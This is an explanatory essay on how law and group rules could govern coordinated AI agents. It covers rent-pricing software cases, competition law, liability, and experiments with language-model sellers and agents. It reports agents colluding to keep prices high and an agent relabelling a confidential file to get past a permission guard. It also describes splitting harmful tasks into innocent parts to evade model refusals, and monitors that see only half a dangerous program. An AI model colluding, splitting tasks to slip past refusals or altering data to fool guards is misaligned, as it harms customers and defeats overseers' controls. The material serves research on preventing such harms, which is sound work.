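New York went furthest with a law on rent-setting software that took effect in December 2025, the first such ban in any state, according to Multifamily Dive. The law bars landlords from pooling any type of data to set rents, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*. RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts its freedom of speech. A federal judge temporarily blocked the law, finding the company "marginally" likely to win on that point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked for reconsideration of the order, which Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* describes as covering only part of the law.

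If software's advice counts as speech, legislators will find it easier to regulate how landlords use the advice than to ban it.

### Europe and Britain

EU law bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it also covers looser forms of coordination. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices don't prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation for them.

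*Eturas* (2016) is the European decision closest to the doorway example. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined in, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above the cap. But sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it.

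A travel agency can become liable if it knows what the shared software does and that others use it, and does nothing. A building manager could give six robot operators similar knowledge by telling them in writing that their machines were blocking every exit.

Britain's ban on agreements works much like the EU's, but British regulators can also investigate a whole market and order changes if they find that its features harm competition, without having to prove that any firm broke the law. In 2014, the Competition Commission, a predecessor of today's CMA, found that conditions in the cement market allowed the big producers to coordinate tacitly. It ordered one of them to sell a plant and restricted the letters in which producers announced price rises to customers. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023.

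Investigations of this kind fix a market but don't compensate its customers. They also take years (the cement inquiry took two), which is too slow to help a person in a blocked room.

### Who pays

When several people cause a single indivisible injury, courts have traditionally let the victim recover full damages from any one of them. This protects a victim who can find only one operator, or only one with money. Whoever pays can usually claim contributions from the rest. Many American states have limited full recovery, so that some defendants pay only their own share. The formulas described earlier for dividing responsibility could help set those shares.

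American price-fixing cases are harsher. Courts triple the damages and hold each conspirator liable for the whole amount, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981) that a conspirator who pays can't make the others contribute. Suppose six sellers overcharge their customers by $10 million. The damages come to $30 million, and if five sellers settle for $1 million each, the sixth could owe the remaining $25 million. Even a defendant with a decent defence therefore has a strong reason to settle early.

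Most of the RealPage litigation so far has ended in settlements. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million for tenants who had sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The same court let five attorneys general seek fines and orders but not damages for their residents, because the private settlements had already covered those damages, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In a separate case, the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports. Because the defendants agreed to these sums to avoid a trial, the settlements don't show how much the software raised rents.

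A new EU product liability directive covers physical harm from products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use alongside the one at issue. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be sound.

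If a fire broke out in the blocked room, an injured person could argue that a robot which stops in doorways without checking the other exits is less safe than people are entitled to expect. All six manufacturers might then be liable, regardless of what each robot's partner was doing. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Someone who was kept in the room for two hours without suffering any of these harms would get no compensation under it, and neither would a tenant who paid too much rent.

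### Agents with no provable intention

The law's devices differ mainly in what a claimant or regulator has to prove:

| Device | Examples | What has to be proved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lawful-means conspiracy | The group mainly wanted to injure the victim | Agents that pursue profit or finish tasks |
| Knowledge of others' acts | French harassment law, *Eturas* | Each participant knew what the others were doing | Participants who never looked |
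| Effect alone | French rights of way, British market investigations | The loss of access or competition | Weak grounds for punishment |
| Shared tool | RealPage settlement, New York's law | Rivals used software that pooled their data | Agents with separate software |

Purpose is the least promising test for autonomous agents. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes a small experiment in which two firms run by Google's Gemini model chose how much to produce of two products. When the instructions mentioned only efficiency, each firm had taken over one product after two rounds. When the instructions aggressively told them to beat the competitor, the firms had only partly specialised after five rounds. Two short runs can't establish a general pattern, and firms may specialise for innocent reasons. But an investigator looking for a guilty purpose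 would have found the worse-sounding instructions at the firms that competed longer.

Rules about shared tools don't depend on intention, and compliance is fairly easy to check. They would cover three robots with the same navigation package, but not three from different manufacturers that learned to keep out of one another's way.

Proving what a program "knows" looks as hard as proving its purpose, so the law can consider what the operator knows instead. A warning that describes the combined effect gives the operator that knowledge, and an operator who still leaves the robot in place after a reasonable time to respond has chosen to do so. Warnings work badly when the harm lasts ten minutes or the operators are anonymous.

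A rule based on effect alone would cover every kind of coordination, including mutual adjustment, but punishing people under it would be harsh, because the owner of the first wheelbarrow can't know that ninety-nine more will follow. An order to clear the way would be easier to defend, with compensation for whoever has to move, as in the French rule about landlocked land. Courts could then fine only the operators who ignore the order. In version B, the judge would have to address the order to both operators in at least one doorway, so somebody would first have to identify them.

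## Which rules for the whole group could prevent the harm?

A court can order an operator to clear a doorway, but usually only after someone has been trapped behind it. To prevent people from being trapped, a rule must cover all the robots together.

### Why approving each agent is not enough

A building manager could test every robot alone before letting it in, but whether this protects anyone depends on which property the manager tests for. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a property compositional if a group has it whenever all its members have it. "Never touches anyone" is compositional, because if no robot touches anyone, the group doesn't either. But "leaves the person a way out" isn't, since in version A of the doorway example each robot passes that test alone, and so does every pair, but the three together fail it.

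*Safety is Non-Compositional* gives the smallest possible counterexample. It has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can get *f*, which is forbidden. One agent has only *u*₁ and the other has only *u*₂, much as one thief might have a bank card and another its PIN. The agents can get *f* only by working together.

The proof works by starting with the capabilities an agent has, adding whatever they unlock, and repeating until nothing new appears. Neither *u*₁ nor *u*₂ unlocks anything alone, but together they unlock *f*. The example can't be smaller, since each agent needs a capability and there must be a forbidden one. It also needs a goal that requires two capabilities at once, because if a single capability were always enough to unlock the next, one of the agents could reach *f* alone.

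The inspector can test a group by pooling everything its members can do and running the same procedure once, which is quick. Keeping a list of dangerous combinations can be much slower. In version B, any choice of one robot from each doorway traps the person, so the list would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With ten robots in each doorway, it would have 1,000.

A single counterexample proves that approving agents separately can't guarantee a safe group, but it doesn't show how often approved agents combine to do harm. The paper reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks, in which AI agents used several tools, included a step that needed more than one thing at once. Most such steps are probably harmless. A travel assistant, for example, can't issue an itinerary until it has booked both a flight and a hotel. The paper acknowledges that the figure isn't evidence of any actual safety incident.

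The model also makes an important simplification by assuming that capabilities never cancel out, so removing an agent can't make a safe group unsafe. In a real room it could, for example if the removed robot had been holding a fire door open.

Franco and Gershenson give an example in which even a careful list of approved agents can't admit every safe pair without also admitting a dangerous one. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 only if it gets a 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that admits both pairs has to include all four agents. But then it also admits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

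This rules out only a perfect list. A manager who banned all receivers would keep everyone safe but would also turn away some harmless pairs.

The evidence is better for people who combine harmless pieces on purpose. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which language models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when given the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session, the models refused only 5.5% to 16.6%. Because the researchers planned the split, these figures don't show how often agents would cause harm this way by accident.

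### Keeping one door open

Whether the group keeps the rule "at least one door stays open" depends on the joint state, meaning where all the robots are at once. A robot can't tell from its own position alone whether it is about to break the rule. It also has to know at least whether another door is clear.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose something is blocking the north door, and two robots check the other two doors at the same moment. Each sees that both are clear and concludes that it can block one and leave the other open. If they pick different doors, all three are blocked. To avoid this, the robots have to know each other's plans or take turns.

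The manager could solve this by issuing two permits for the three doors and letting robots stop only in a doorway that has one. Robots can then block at most two doors, and each robot only has to know whether its doorway has a permit. A robot that breaks down in a doorway keeps a permit in use but doesn't endanger the third door. However, the permits only limit blocking by robots. If somebody stacks chairs in the third doorway, the manager has to withdraw a permit and get a robot to move.

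A simpler rule forbids robots from ever stopping in the north doorway. Each robot can obey it without knowing anything about the others. The rule is less flexible than the permits, and it fails if the caretaker locks the north door.

The rule also has to specify which robots must move if the group breaks it. In version B, one robot might leave the north doorway while another leaves the east, and the person would still be stuck. A workable rule might require every robot in the doorway nearest the person to leave. An operator who runs both robots in that doorway can comply alone, which is one advantage of the peer oversight described earlier. Requiring platoons to open gaps before a ramp is also a joint-state rule, and a roadside computer can tell each truck how far to fall back.

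Monitoring programs need the same information as the robots. Franco and Gershenson describe two agents that each run half of a dangerous program. A monitor attached to one agent checks only a harmless half, so it would approve the request even if it could recognise the whole program perfectly. A monitor with access to both agents' records could combine the halves, but the agents may belong to different companies.

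Predicting everything a group might do is hard even with full access. If each of ten robots can be in 100 different situations, the group can be in 100¹⁰ situations, or a hundred billion billion. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a group can be as hard as problems with no known fast solution, even when each member is simple enough to check completely. The permit system avoids most of this work because the manager only has to keep count of the doors.

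### Fines, hidden penalties and an extra seller

Markets have nothing like an open door that an inspector can check, so researchers have tested other group rules on sellers. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms, each run by a language model, that repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The firms could keep prices up by dividing the market so that each made mostly one product.

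The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. The second added a written ban on colluding and dividing the market to each firm's instructions. In the third, a public "governance graph" set out the stages a firm could pass through (active, warned, fined and suspended), what would move it from one to the next, and how it could return to good standing.

One program compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds, and another imposed the penalties. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two rounds of competitive behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a fine. The firms received notices every round about their status and the penalties they faced.

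| Arrangement | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini even scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The governance graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models.

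A ban by itself leaves collusion as profitable as before. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance that colluding leads to a penalty, *S* is what the penalty costs the firm, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier example of two shops, charging the high price earned each shop an extra 2.25 a week. If an inspector has a 10% chance of catching them in any week, the penalty has to cost each shop at least 22.5.

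The results are strong, but they may overstate how much customers would gain. The program that detected collusion used much the same measures as the score, so firms could have learned to look competitive on those measures while keeping prices up. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines may account for some of that. Suspending one of two firms leaves customers with a monopolist until the other returns, and the system did this 12 times. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that real markets are more complicated than theirs.

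*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues had used. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices under the instructions that stressed profit. Garra scored the results on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Score | Runs above the competitive price |
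|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning about monitoring | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalties | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning worked better than the written ban in the other experiment but, like the ban, less well than a penalty. Each round, the penalty system multiplied a seller's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection and subtracted the result from its profit. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator, so a rule can influence agents that have never been told about it.

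This remedy adds a seller, which gives customers another option. The extra seller charged random prices centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With three sellers, the competitive price fell to 1.38, and the two original sellers ended up charging less than that.

Seven runs with one model can't establish exact effects. The penalty formula also used the true competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. As Garra points out, adding a seller is a much bigger step than monitoring a market, because somebody has to run a business that sells things.

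### When a written rule was enough

Enforcement doesn't always work better than instructions. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), an AI agent decided who should work on a confidential file. Its own organisation had a specialist, but an outside specialist usually offered a higher reward. A rule barred the agent from sending the file outside without approval or authorised removal of sensitive material. There were 384 trials of each of six arrangements.

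| Arrangement | Trials in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given or enforced | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 |

The first guard failed because the agent could alter the file, for instance by relabelling it, and so change the permission the guard checked. All 22 violations happened in trials that allowed this. The detailed instruction had ruled this out by stating that relabelling doesn't lift a restriction.

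The two arrangements with no violations were the detailed instruction and the better guard. The agent never tried to break the rule when it had the detailed instruction. With the better guard, it tried in 51 trials, but the guard stopped it every time, and in 44 of those trials the agent went on to finish the job properly.

Two differences probably explain why a written rule worked here but not on the two firms. First, the agent lost little by obeying, since it could ask for approval and earn 9 points instead of 10, whereas a firm that stops dividing a market may give up profit every round. Second, the agent could tell by itself whether it was about to break the rule, but whether a firm is dividing a market depends partly on what the other firm makes. The experiments used different models and tasks, however, so this comparison is only suggestive. The true violation rate could also be nearly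 1%, even though there were no violations in 384 trials.

Only one agent made decisions in that experiment. In a separate test, Abdullah X had four agents share 100 units of computing power and capped each request at 30. Telling the agents about the cap made those that needed less than 30 more likely to request exactly 30. Among self-interested agents, such requests rose from none in 256 to 7. Among agents told to maximise everyone's total benefit, they rose from 2 to 16. Both figures fell to zero when the agents were also told to request only what they needed.

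Without a cap, telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to maximise the total benefit lowered the group's efficiency from 0.997 to 0.825. Some copies asked for enough to meet the whole group's demand, which left too little for others. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as an idea to test.

### When agents copy one another

A group rule is harder to enforce once agents start copying those that break it. In the classic model of how behaviour spreads, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before they do. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person joins, then the second joins after seeing the first, and eventually all ten have joined. If five people instead have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the average threshold is still 4.5, but only the five with a threshold of 0 ever join.

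*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) extends this model to institutions in which some people have more influence than others. Each member starts behaving harmfully when the total pressure from colleagues who already do so reaches the member's threshold, and never stops. Suppose four colleagues can exert pressures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on an employee with a threshold of 1.5. She can withstand any two of them, because no pair can exert more than 1.4. The three most influential can exert 1.6, enough to make her join in.

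An institution can withstand any *k* wrongdoers if and only if every member can withstand their own *k* most influential colleagues. If all members pass this test, nobody joins the wrongdoers at the first step. The pressure then stays the same, so nobody joins later either.

But to work together, colleagues also need to influence one another. Suppose each member must have some pair of colleagues who can exert a combined pressure of 0.8 on that member. The safest arrangement is for each of the pair to exert 0.4, since an uneven split would give one of them more. If the least resistant member has a threshold of 0.6, one wrongdoer can't sway that member, but the pair can if both are wrongdoers. No arrangement that meets the requirement avoids this.

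In general, if *r* colleagues must be able to exert a combined pressure of Λ, then the *k* most influential colleagues can exert at least

*k*Λ/*r* if *k* is less than *r*, and Λ otherwise.

Spreading the influence more widely therefore helps. If the 0.8 comes from four colleagues instead of two, each needs to exert only 0.2, and it takes three wrongdoers to reach the threshold of 0.6. But all four still exert 0.8, so spreading influence protects people only against small groups.

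Whether harmful conduct spreads also depends on who influences whom. In an example from Harris and Topaz, the conduct would spread in one isolated group but die out in another. If each group influences the other as much as itself, the conduct dies out in both, but it can spread once more than about 65% of each group's influence stays within the group.

Harris and Topaz model people and don't test the model on data from real institutions. They also assume that useful coordination and harmful conduct spread through the same influence. Robots could separate the two by accepting collision warnings from one another but taking instructions about doorways only from the manager. This separation is harder for language-model agents, which often receive both as ordinary text.

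The model explains how a habit such as stopping in doorways could spread through a fleet of robots. It doesn't show when the stopped robots would trap someone. That depends on which doorways they stop in.

### Cooperation, shared data and membership

Group rules can hinder cooperation that people want. Two robots carrying a wardrobe may have to stop in the same doorway, and they couldn't lift the wardrobe if coordinating were banned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a survey of anti-collusion measures that lists how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

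A rule about the outcome restricts agents less than a ban on coordination. The permits let robots plan together freely, provided that one door stays open. The experiment with the confidential file also suggests that a good rule need not prevent much useful work. With no rule in place, the agent did the job properly in 332 trials and did what the rule would forbid in 46. With the better guard, it did the job properly in 367. Even if the agent also finished the job in those 46 trials, the guard kept only 11 jobs from getting done.

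Another objection is that checking a group rule requires data about the whole group, which the members could use to collude. In the pricing experiments described earlier, prices rose less when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. Publishing the rule can also have side effects, as when the agents sharing computing power began asking for exactly the cap.

The best reply is to let a referee collect the data without passing it on. A robot that requests a permit learns only whether it can have one, and Garra's sellers didn't see the regulator's calculations. But a seller can't challenge a penalty it doesn't know about. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their rules public and kept a permanent log of every penalty, partly so that others could check them. A referee could do the same while keeping each firm's recent prices confidential, although privacy law may limit what firms can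 give even a referee.

The hardest objection to group rules is that it may be unclear who belongs to the group or who has the authority to set its rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. In a warehouse, one company may run every robot and can impose any rule. In a shopping centre, several companies may have to accept common rules before their robots can enter. In open environments, such as much of the internet, no central authority governs all the agents. An operator there may also be able to escape a rule by splitting its agents up or giving them new identities.

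One reply is to apply the rule to a place instead of a list of members. If anything that stops in a doorway needs a permit, the manager doesn't have to know which robots are working together, and an owner gains nothing by dividing a fleet among six companies. This works only where someone can refuse entry or remove whatever breaks the rule. For online sellers, the closest equivalent is a marketplace that lets sellers trade only if they accept monitoring. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not enforce its rules strictly, though, because it can also profit from high prices.
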